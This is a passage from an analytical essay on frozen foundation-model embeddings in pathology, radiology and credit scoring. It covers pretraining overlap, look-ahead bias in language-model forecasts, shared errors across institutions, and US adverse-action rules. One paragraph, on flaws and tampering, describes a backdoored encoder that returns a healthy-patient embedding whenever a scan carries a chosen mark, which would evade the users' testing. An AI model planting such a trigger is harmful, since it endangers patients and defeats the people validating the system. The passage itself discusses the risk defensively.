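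A hospital that knows its diagnoses are associated with its scanners can therefore use a probe, or better the CRoMa margin, to choose between encoders. But a probe is a poor way to decide which attributes to worry about. The hospital should first check which attributes are associated with the label in its own training data, which needs only a table of counts and no access to the encoder. If sex is associated with the diagnosis there, Kim and colleagues' low figure for sex is not reassuring, because a new head on the same embeddings could learn to use sex as a predictor. The direct test is to try the head on cases where the association is broken, such as cancer slides from the hospital that supplied only benign slides for training.

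These studies all used medical images, but the same reasoning should apply to embeddings of payment histories. A bank that can predict customers' sex from an embedding still does not know whether its credit score depends on sex. To test this, the bank would need to know the sex of at least some borrowers, which lenders do not always record.

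## Test results inflated by pretraining data

Pretraining overlap occurs when an encoder was pretrained on data from patients in the test set. The test result can then be better than the pipeline's performance on new patients. The usual safeguard, testing a head on patients who weren't in its training set, doesn't prevent this, because the encoder may have already processed those patients. Kim and colleagues left three chest X-ray encoders, RAD-DINO, CheXzero and CheSS, out of their main analysis because the encoders' pretraining data overlapped with the Boston hospital's images.

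An encoder's embeddings of images from its pretraining data may contain more detail than its embeddings of new ones, even though self-supervised pretraining gives it no labels to store. Suppose a head correctly classifies 90% of the images the encoder has seen and 80% of new ones. If 60% of the test images were in the pretraining data, the measured accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%, but the accuracy for the hospital's next patients will be 80%.

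Test labels do sometimes get into the pretraining data. Some encoders learn from X-rays together with radiologists' reports, and software had extracted the test labels in the Boston data from such reports. Kim and colleagues excluded two further models, MedCLIP and PubMedCLIP, from the study altogether because their pretraining data included those reports.

An encoder may also have been pretrained on data from other patients at the test hospital, with the same scanners, stains and mix of diseases. The test result is a fair estimate for that hospital but probably too optimistic for others. In forecasting, the main danger is that the encoder has learned from data about events after the prediction date. This look-ahead bias can occur even if the pretraining data contains no test cases, because other documents describe what happened next.

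### Overlap in medical tests

Medical researchers often pretrain and test models on the same public collections. One is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which holds tumour slides from many hospitals. Nine of the 20 pathology encoders that Grisi and colleagues compared had TCGA slides in their pretraining data.

Midnight-12k's developers pretrained it only on TCGA. On TCGA-4x4, a test with four cancer types from four TCGA centres, it had the highest median CRoMa margin, at 0.40 against 0.16 for the runner-up. The margin is positive when tissue type affects the distances between embeddings more than the hospital does. On the Dutch Camelyon slides, Midnight-12k came only seventh, with 0.11. This difference suggests that overlap with the pretraining data inflated the TCGA-4x4 result, but Midnight-12k also came first on Tolkach-ESCA, a test with oesophageal tissue from three collections outside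 TCGA, with 0.58 against 0.44 for the runner-up.

Grisi and colleagues added the TCGA cases that the Tolkach-ESCA test normally leaves out. Midnight-12k's median margin was 0.82 on the TCGA cases and 0.60 on the other cases. A margin m corresponds to a distance ratio of (1 + m)/(1 − m), so tiles of different tissue from the same centre were about 10 times as far away as matching tiles from another centre on the TCGA cases, and about 4 times as far away on the other cases. They report this as a 2.5-fold gain, and no other encoder gained more than 1.47-fold.

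However, every encoder gained on the TCGA cases, even the control pretrained on ordinary photographs (1.21-fold), so these cases seem to be easier. The median gain was 1.36-fold for the nine encoders with TCGA in their pretraining data and 1.26-fold for the other eleven. Since Midnight-12k also led on the non-TCGA cases, Grisi and colleagues conclude that overlap "amplifies, rather than creates" its advantage. Even this may be too strong, because Phikon's developers also used only TCGA and Phikon gained just 1.35-fold. Something else about Midnight-12k may explain its unusual gain. Exposure also doesn't guarantee a good score, since GPFM is the only encoder of the 20 whose developers report using Camelyon, and it ranked 16th on that dataset.

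Overlap with pretraining data may also have helped MOOZY, the slide encoder whose heads lost the least accuracy when hospital and diagnosis coincided in the training data. Its developers used 56 public datasets, including PANDA, and Grisi and colleagues took the prostate slides for that test from PANDA too. But MOOZY's heads also held up well on an external collection, so the overlap probably doesn't fully explain the result.

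Excluding models whose pretraining data overlap with the test data often removes the models that matter most, because public data that are good for testing are also good for pretraining. Of the six encoders that Kim and colleagues kept for their main analysis, only one was pretrained on chest X-rays. The three they set aside were all chest X-ray specialists, which a hospital would be more likely to choose. Neidlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on proprietary cohorts, but outsiders can't easily repeat such a test.

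### Forecasting with hindsight

Suppose an analyst wants to find out whether news headlines predict share prices. She uses a frozen language model, trained on text up to 2024, to turn headlines into embeddings. She trains a head on headlines and returns from 2015 to 2019 and tests it on 2020. The head has learned nothing from 2020, but the language model's training text covered the pandemic, the collapse of air travel and the boom in video calls. The model's embedding of a January 2020 headline about Zoom may reflect how well the company did later that year.

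The head can learn to exploit this, because the encoder was also pretrained on text written after the training years. If one direction in the embedding reflects whether a company did well afterwards, it predicts returns from 2015 to 2019, so training gives it weight. That direction still predicts returns in the 2020 test, but it stops working when the analyst starts trading, because the encoder can't have learned from text that hasn't been written yet. A fair test of a forecast for day t would use z = E_t(x), where E_t is trained only on text written before t, but the analyst used E_2024 throughout.

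Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried to measure look-ahead bias by hiding company names. They asked GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, whether each headline was good or bad news for the company's shares, then asked again with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". For both versions, they simulated a strategy that buys shares after good news and bets against them after bad news. If hindsight helped, the strategy should have earned more with the names than without them on headlines from before October 2021.

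| Headlines | Period | Daily return with names (basis points) | Daily return with names hidden (basis points) | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
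| Thomson Reuters, large companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

To Glasserman and Lin's surprise, the strategy earned more when company names were hidden. They attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's judgment of the headline, and conclude that this effect outweighed any benefit from look-ahead bias.

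GPT-3.5 may still have had considerable hindsight from its pretraining data. Given the headline that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, it rated the news as bad for Allergan, whose shares then rose by 6%. The deal failed six months later and the shares fell by 15%. Glasserman and Lin suspect that the model drew on what it had learned about the failure, which would mean that hindsight made its next-day forecast worse. A company can also remain identifiable when its name is hidden. The altered headline still mentioned Pfizer and the price, which would be enough for many readers to recognise the deal.

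In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) developed a more direct test. They assume that some events are unpredictable from the information available at the time, so a model that predicts them must have learned about them in training. For example, if a model is given a company's earnings call from October 2019 and lists a coronavirus pandemic among the risks, it almost certainly didn't get this from the call. Sarkar and Vafa found look-ahead bias in predictions of risk factors from earnings calls and of election winners from candidates' biographies. Another version of the paper also covers the limitations of prompting-based fixes, such as telling the model to ignore later events.

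### Models with a cutoff date

The cleanest solution is to train a separate language model for each date, using only text from before that date. Researchers were doing this with small models by 2025, although in 2023 Glasserman and Lin had considered it computationally infeasible for the foreseeable future.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced two series of date-limited models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, and found only "modest" look-ahead bias in predicting returns from news. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), a strategy based on a date-limited model had a Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that excess return) of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary model. This result is harder to interpret because the paper attributes the gap to both look-ahead bias and the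 ordinary model's greater capacity.

Comparing versions of the same model avoids much of this confusion. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They filtered web pages by crawl date, so the 2015 model's training data may include pages much older than 2015 but none newer. The models then rated 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral news for a company's shares. The clean test used the model whose cutoff was the year before each headline, while the other test used the 2024 model for all of them. Yan and colleagues ran the same comparison on other date-limited series, including PIT, whose models have 4 billion parameters.

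| Model | Return per standard deviation, clean (basis points) | Return per standard deviation, with hindsight (basis points) | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

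The return columns show how much the next day's return rises when a model's rating rises by one standard deviation. Without hindsight, the two strongest models retain 86% to 96% of their performance, while the two weaker ones retain only about 60% of their Sharpe ratio.

The abstract of *DatedGPT* also gives a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which is easy to mistake for the amount by which hindsight raises returns. Yan and colleagues fitted

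next-day return = β₁ × s_clean + β₂ × (s_hindsight − s_clean) + other terms

where s is the rating from each version. The premium is the return associated with one standard deviation of the difference between the two ratings. When they disagree, then, the one with hindsight tends to be right. But the return per standard deviation of the full rating rose by only 4.7 basis points, from 28.3 to 33.0.

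Part of that increase may come from better general language ability rather than hindsight, since the 2024 model scored slightly higher than the 2013 one on general language tests (41.8 against 39.4). Yan and colleagues, however, think better training data are unlikely to explain the gain. Testing the models on headlines from after 2024 would help separate the two explanations, because no version was trained on data from that period.

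These experiments asked language models for a verdict, whereas *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) is closer to the usual frozen-encoder pipeline. It describes combining news embeddings from date-limited models for each company and day, removing the part that known company characteristics predict, and using each number in the remainder as a trading signal. Any profit from those signals is free of look-ahead bias by construction.

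The bias may be much larger in long-range forecasts. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) found that embeddings from Llama-2, an ordinary language model, predicted returns at long horizons even when the news was more than three years old. According to the paper's calibration, the model's knowledge of later events from pretraining could explain this. This is plausible because far more text describes which companies did well over a decade than how a share moved on a particular day. The "modest" bias in next-day forecasts therefore does not show that the bias would be small when predicting defaults a year ahead.

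### What PRAGMA's paper leaves open

Revolut pretrained PRAGMA on customers' events from 25 months between 2023 and 2025. Ostroukhov and colleagues state that each test input contains only events from before the prediction date, so a customer's later payments can't enter the embedding directly. But those payments could still have influenced the encoder's parameters during pretraining. If a customer applied for credit in early 2024 and defaulted that autumn, her missed payments may be in the pretraining data.

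The paper gives no dates for the test sets and doesn't state whether the 26 million pretraining records included test customers. It mentions only "pre-defined folds and splits", which could have been made carefully by date and customer, or at random.

The 25-month window started in 2023 and could have ended in any month of 2025. The credit-scoring test applications must date from about April 2025 or earlier, because the paper appeared in April 2026 and a default within twelve months takes a year to observe. They can all have come after the window only if it ended by about April 2025, and they would then have to come from the few months between its end and that date. Ostroukhov and colleagues describe the credit dataset as spanning multiple years, so at least some of it falls within or before the window, though this could be the part they used for training.

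Overlap with the pretraining data is unlikely to explain most of the fine-tuned model's lead over Revolut's older credit model. The middle-sized PRAGMA with LoRA had an area under the precision-recall curve 98% higher than the older model's. It beat the same network trained from scratch by only 13%, so the network without pretraining was about 75% better than the older model. This is less reassuring about the frozen embedding, because it comes entirely from the pretrained encoder.

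Revolut could test this with fairly little compute, since pretraining the smallest PRAGMA took about two days on 16 GPUs. It could pretrain one copy on events up to the end of 2023 and another on an equally large sample from the whole window, then train a head on each copy using the same 2024 applications and compare the two heads.

### Checking for overlap

The first thing to check is the developer's list of pretraining data. Grisi and colleagues compiled such a list for their encoders, but they warn that some developers disclose only part of their data. For nine of the 20 tile encoders, the pretraining slides were proprietary. Knowing where proprietary slides came from can sometimes be enough to judge overlap unlikely. Virchow2's came from a New York cancer centre, so they are unlikely to include the Dutch slides in Camelyon. The list also has to cover the data behind any model from which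 the encoder was distilled. H0-mini's developers used TCGA slides, but they distilled it from H-optimus-0, which had been trained on 500,000 proprietary slides.

A hospital that doesn't know which cases were in an encoder's pretraining data can test it on patients who arrived after pretraining ended. It needs to know the cutoff date and that the supplier hasn't updated the encoder since. This test doesn't replace external validation, because if the hospital supplied pretraining data, its new patients' images are still made with the same scanners and stains as the images in that data.

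Lenders and investors can do the equivalent with an out-of-time test, in which every test case is later than the data used to train the encoder and the head. A fall in performance after the encoder's cutoff may be due to look-ahead bias or to a change in the market. In Glasserman and Lin's test on web headlines, the strategy's daily return fell from 25.1 to 16.3 basis points after the cutoff when company names were shown. It fell more when the names were hidden, from 31.0 to 11.1, although hiding them should have reduced look-ahead bias and so made the drop smaller.

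For language models, users can also check the stated training cutoff. Yan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly, on company headlines from each quarter. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity rose steadily after that date, as expected if its training data included no later text. Such an average would probably not reveal a few stray documents from later years.

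Membership tests estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) builds on them by estimating how likely the model is to have seen each prompt in training, then checking whether forecasts are more accurate for the prompts it more likely saw. It treats a positive correlation as a sign of look-ahead bias. But headlines about large companies are more likely to be in the training data and may also be easier to judge, which would produce the same correlation. The model could also have learned the outcome from a different document, so a forecast can have look-ahead bias even if the prompt wasn't in the training data.

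When few test images were in the pretraining data, a membership test's results for individual images are hard to use. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test images overlap with the pretraining data, and the membership test detects 30% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 60 overlapping images and 490 others. Removing all 550 would still leave 140 overlapping images in the test set. Many membership tests also need the model's internal probabilities or errors, which a hospital doesn't get from a cloud service that returns only embeddings.

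## Errors shared by many users of one model

A test on data the model didn't see in pretraining still measures only one user's errors. A bank may find that it wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants, but the test doesn't show whether other banks refuse the same people. If they all do, those applicants can't get a loan. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where every decision-maker fails the same person. They suspect that a common cause is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same system, or systems that share a component such as training data or a foundation model.

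### Measuring the overlap

Their measure compares how often all systems fail the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

ratio = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ is the share of people the first system fails, f₂ the share the second fails, and so on up to the k-th. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of these applicants, and the ratio is 1. If their errors are identical, all three refuse the same 10%, and the ratio is 100.

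Values in between are harder to interpret, because some applicants are difficult for any lender to assess. Suppose 10% of sound applicants have short credit histories, and each lender wrongly refuses 55% of them but only 5% of everyone else. Each lender's overall error rate is still 10%. Even if the lenders share nothing and decide independently within each group, all three refuse 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 1.7% of sound applicants, which gives a ratio of about 17.

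Now suppose the three lenders train separate heads on one encoder that gives 2% of sound applicants the same embeddings as people who default. A head always gives identical embeddings the same score, so no head can tell these applicants from defaulters. If all three lenders refuse them, and each independently refuses another 8% of sound applicants, then all three refuse about 2.1% of sound applicants.

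| Three lenders, each wrongly refusing 10% | Refused by all three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.1% | 1 |
| Nothing shared, but some applicants are hard to assess | 1.7% | 17 |
| Shared encoder misrepresents 2% of applicants | 2.1% | 21 |
| Identical errors | 10% | 100 |

Researchers can't distinguish the second case from the third by the ratio alone. They would also have to train the heads on different encoders and check whether the lenders still refuse the same people.

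The ratio can also be high when few people are affected. If three lenders make identical errors, it is 100 when each wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants, but 10,000 when each wrongly refuses 1%. A shared model can also make fewer errors on average while excluding more people completely. If it cut each lender's error rate from 10% to 5%, wrong refusals would halve, but 5% of sound applicants would be refused by all three lenders, compared with 0.1% if the lenders made independent errors at the 10% rate.

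### Shared data and shared foundation models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues first tested the effect of sharing training data. They trained models for different tasks either on the same people or on different people drawn at random from the same dataset. One dataset has 1,000 German credit contracts. One model predicted whether each loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether its amount exceeded 2,000. With US Census survey data, three models predicted employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance.

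Training models on the same people's data usually made their errors overlap more, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly the same whether or not the models were trained on the same people, so a lender that looked only at accuracy wouldn't have noticed the overlap. Comparing racial groups in the census data wouldn't have revealed it either, because the ratio stayed close to 1 when calculated for groups but was higher for individuals.

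Sharing a foundation model gave more mixed results. The researchers trained one model to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to detect necklaces. They built both models in three ways: by training a linear head on frozen embeddings from CLIP, a foundation model pretrained on images and text; by fine-tuning CLIP; and by training the same kind of network from scratch. The errors of the networks trained from scratch overlapped most, followed by those of the frozen version and then the fine-tuned one. The researchers had expected the most overlap in the frozen version, because its two models share the most. They suggest that CLIP's broad pretraining kept the frozen and fine-tuned versions from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

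A second experiment used the language model RoBERTa on four collections of text. The frozen version again had more overlapping errors than the fine-tuned one, and adjusting 0.08% of the parameters gave about the same overlap as adjusting all of them. This experiment did not include networks trained from scratch. The collections contained unrelated texts, so the researchers could compare only groups, not individuals.

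Freezing the encoder seems to produce more shared errors than fine-tuning it. But avoiding foundation models may not reduce them if everyone trains from scratch on the same small public dataset. The size of the effect in lending is unknown, because the models studied had different tasks, while lenders all predict much the same thing.

### How a more accurate shared model can lower welfare

Shared errors can also hurt the decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm available to both. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate and have independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate, and candidates always accept.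 Welfare is the total value of the people hired.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that two hiring firms both choose it, even though both would do better if neither used it. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

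A small example shows how this happens. Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The firms' own rankings then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire works out as follows:

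| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they get 1.236 each, compared with 1.241 when both use their own rankings. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both firms, whereas with independent rankings one firm may still rate that candidate highly when the other doesn't. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% of the time with their own rankings.

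The loss here is only about 0.5%, though Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%. The effect also depends on the kind of error in the rankings. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference compared with using independent rankings of equal accuracy. With some other kinds of error and 15 candidates, the firm hiring second does better with the shared ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. However, independent rankings can help much more when there are many firms. If very large errors are rare enough, many firms with independent rankings together hire almost only the best candidates, even if each firm's ranking is poor.

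I am cautious about applying this result to medicine or lending because it depends on firms competing for a few candidates. One hospital's correct diagnosis doesn't stop another from making the same one, and a bank can lend to more than one person. Excluding individuals is the more relevant danger in both fields.

### Measurements from hiring and language models

The best evidence from systems in use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants play a set of online games, and pymetrics keeps the resulting features for 330 days. Separately trained models then use these features to decide whether to recommend the applicant for different positions. This setup resembles one encoder with many heads, although no foundation model produced the features.

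Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have got none (0.418⁴). Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, again more than expected by chance.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. None of the 939 applicants with usable results was rejected by every model, and 52 models recommended even the least successful applicant. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated applications only to positions that shared applicants with the ones a person had actually applied to. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

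For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, which did not all use the same screening system. Rejections in that experiment overlapped as much as they would if the companies had decided independently. The researchers therefore think the extra overlap at pymetrics may come from having a single vendor. The comparison is weakened by the experiment's design, which made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unrelated employers would tend to reject some of the same people. The pymetrics data also don't show who would have done a job well, so some of these rejections may have been correct.

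Researchers can measure language models' errors directly because they know the right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on three datasets, more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. One of its measures is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, this would happen a third of the time by chance.

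In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much such results depend on the correlation assumed to arise by chance. When they accounted for some questions being harder than others, the excess correlation between models fell sharply, and in some cases became slightly negative. The same problem arises with applicants who have short credit histories.

However, adjusting for how hard each case is can also hide real monoculture. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, each of which combines many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed only these forests, the errors didn't seem correlated, because anyone all the forests got wrong counted as a hard case. The correlation appeared once they added other kinds of model. A regulator who compared only lenders that use the same encoder could miss their shared errors for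 the same reason.

Jo and colleagues examined several hundred mostly open language models and found groups whose error patterns matched their developers rather than the subject of the questions. They conclude that some monoculture exists in this collection. They can't tell whether monoculture is absent or hidden in the smaller collection of well-known models.

### Whether banks and hospitals share encoders

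The Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have warned that financial firms could come to depend on a small number of AI suppliers. A weakness in a widely used model could then make many firms misjudge the same risk. The Board has also said that authorities lack the data to monitor this well.

To check whether lenders that use the same model make the same errors, researchers would need to know which model and version each lender uses, and what happened to the same applicants at different lenders. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues point out that companies disclose so little about how they build their systems that shared components are often nearly impossible to identify. Privacy rules can also prevent researchers from linking one person's results across organisations.

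The published examples from finance don't show that competing banks share an encoder. Revolut, Visa and Nubank each built their own. Revolut's PRAGMA does create a similar risk within one company, since it can serve both credit scoring and fraud detection. If it represents a customer's history badly, Revolut might refuse her a loan and also block her payments. (US guidance for banks calls the combined risk from models that depend on each other aggregate model risk.)

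TabPFN is a more likely source of errors shared across banks, because many lenders could use the same pretrained model. Baesens and colleagues found that its latest version predicts too few defaults. If many banks used it without recalibration, they could all set aside too little capital at the same time.

In medicine, Guo and colleagues tested Stanford's patient-record encoder at hospitals in Toronto and Boston, which shows that hospitals can share a model. It is much less clear how common this is in routine care, because Neidlinger and colleagues' count of approved pathology tools doesn't show how many contain a foundation model or how many use the same one.

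If hospitals share encoders, second opinions may lose some of their value. Suppose two hospitals each miss 10% of a certain kind of tumour. If their errors are independent, a patient with such a tumour who visits both has a 1% chance that neither finds it. If both rely on the same encoder, and it can't represent the tumour's distinguishing features, the chance could be as high as 10%. Patients couldn't tell that the hospitals shared an encoder, because the tools might have different names and come from different companies.

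### Flaws and tampering in a shared encoder

If an encoder discards information, no head trained only on its embeddings can recover it. Heads can also inherit subtler flaws, such as the hospital signatures in pathology embeddings. In their chest X-ray study, Glocker and colleagues trained three heads on one encoder, and all three fell short by similar amounts for the same groups, women on one task and Black patients on another.

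Changing the design of the head therefore made little difference. But all three heads also used the same training images and labels, so the encoder may not be the only cause. Training each head on data from a different hospital would better show how much of the flaw comes from the encoder.

Someone who tampered with an encoder could affect all its users in a similar way. For example, they could make it produce the embedding of a healthy patient whenever a scan contains a particular mark. Hospitals that built heads on this encoder would find nothing wrong when testing them, as long as no test image contained the mark. A hospital that keeps its own frozen copy is safe from later tampering, but not from tampering before the download.

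### The case for sharing a model

More people look for faults in a shared model. Hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's sepsis alert, so researchers could test the same product in many places and pool the results. If every hospital had built its own, most of the alerts would probably have been tested much less. Still, much of the testing came after hospitals had adopted Epic's alert, so patients were exposed to its weaknesses in the meantime.

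Repairs to a shared model can spread to its users, as errors do. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders, so individual hospitals do not have to repeat that work. But a repair reaches a hospital's patients only after the hospital has retrained and retested its heads.

Separate heads and local data may also keep errors from coinciding. At pymetrics, differently trained models used common features, and no applicant in the simulation failed all of them. This works when the features contain the needed information and the heads use it differently, so it can't help the 2% of applicants in the lending example whom the encoder makes indistinguishable from defaulters.

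*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and doubts that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. It finds a different objection more convincing, that relying on one algorithm yields less information than using many. For example, if one lender approves an applicant whom the others refused, and she repays, that is evidence that the others may have been wrong. If all the lenders use the same model and refuse her, they never get that evidence.

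A lender could get some of this benefit by using a second model, based on named variables, to check the applicants it refuses. If it lent to everyone either model approved, it would wrongly refuse fewer people but also lend to more people who default. It could limit its losses by making small loans to a random selection of the applicants on whom the two models disagree.

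## The reasons that lenders and makers of medical devices must give

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant has to tell her why. No similar rule lets a patient demand to know why a diagnostic device flagged her scan. The rules for lending and medical devices also differ in what counts as an explanation.

"Reasons" can mean three things. A reason for a single decision is what counted against a particular person, such as two missed payments. An account of how the system works describes its inputs, its design and the data it learned from. Evidence of performance shows how often the system is right, for example by comparing predicted default rates with actual ones. Reasons for single decisions are the hardest for a user of frozen embeddings to supply. The user can produce evidence of performance by testing, and can explain how the system works if the encoder's developer discloses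 enough.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Refused applicants | Reasons for the decision |
| US guidance on bank models (not binding) | The bank's own reviewers | An account of the system and evidence of performance |
| EU data protection law | People subject to automated decisions, on request | An account of how their data led to the result |
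| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Lenders that use a system, and their applicants | An account and evidence for lenders, the main elements of the decision for applicants |
| US medical device law | The regulator, and doctors through the labelling | Evidence of performance and a general account |

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

US lenders' duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The duty can arise before a formal application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, treats it as a refusal when a lender tells someone asking about a mortgage that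 it would not approve one because of her past bankruptcy.

A lender's reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or that her credit score was too low. According to the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

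When a lender uses embeddings, it is unclear what the factors are. Suppose the head adds up 1,024 weighted numbers, and the 312th lowered an applicant's score the most. "Dimension 312" accurately describes something the head scored, but the applicant learns nothing about her finances from it. It also isn't a stable fact about the decision, because rotating the embedding and the weights together can change which dimension lowered her score the most without changing the score.

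The lender therefore has to look for its reasons in the encoder's inputs, such as card payments and overdrafts. It doesn't have to describe what the encoder did with them, because it needn't explain how a factor affected its decision. But it has to work out which inputs mattered most, and the methods for doing that also have problems.

A long payment history may also contain no small set of events that mattered much more than the rest. If 2,000 events contributed equally to a refusal, any four of them would account for only 0.2% of the effect, and it would be absurd to call them the principal reasons. The lender could group events under headings such as "recent cash withdrawals", but the ranking of the reasons would then depend on how the lender chose the groups. A credit model with 20 named variables rarely has this problem, because the analyst has already grouped the events into variables.

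Lenders can't avoid the difficulty by using a standard form. The CFPB publishes four sample refusal notices in an appendix to Regulation B. According to the copy of the appendix on CustomsMobile, a lender that ticks the closest reason on the list hasn't met its duty if that wasn't the reason it used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Similarly, if a model rejected an application mainly because of payments to betting sites, "insufficient income" would be the wrong reason even if the applicant's income was low.

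### The consumer bureau's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB twice explained how this duty applies to complex models. In a May 2022 circular, the bureau told lenders that they may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) quotes the bureau as writing that lenders can't excuse themselves on the grounds that their technology is "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new".

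In September 2023, the CFPB (2024) released a second circular, later printed in the Federal Register, that rejected checklist reasons that don't match the real ones. The CFPB (2023) was particularly concerned about data from outside an applicant's credit file. Some of this data, such as the order in which someone makes card payments, has no intuitive connection with repaying a loan.

On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew both circulars along with more than 60 other documents. Its notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives three general grounds: the bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms, it is cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on the old guidance. The notice gives no specific objection to either circular and describes the withdrawals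 as "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, still lists both as withdrawn.

The withdrawal did not remove lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons. CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are statements of policy and can't impose legal requirements on lenders. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot say why its model refused someone still breaks the law.

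The CFPB is less likely to act against a lender that departs from its withdrawn guidance, because it has promised not to give priority to such cases. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the duty to give accurate reasons, and applicants can sue. But an applicant who receives a plausible false reason is unlikely to notice, because only the lender can compare the reason with the model.

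### Discrimination after the rule of April 2026

The bureau made a larger change on 22 April 2026 with CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). This final rule ends liability for disparate impact under Regulation B, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The bureau's summary of the rule lists only these three subjects, not the duty to give reasons.

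Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women. Under the old "effects test", this gap could be grounds for a case even if nobody knew what the model computed. The lender could defend itself by showing that the model met a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory method could reasonably meet. That defence might have been hard to sustain for a lender using a frozen encoder, because training another head takes minutes. The lender could try hundreds of heads and look for one that predicts default about as well with a smaller gap.

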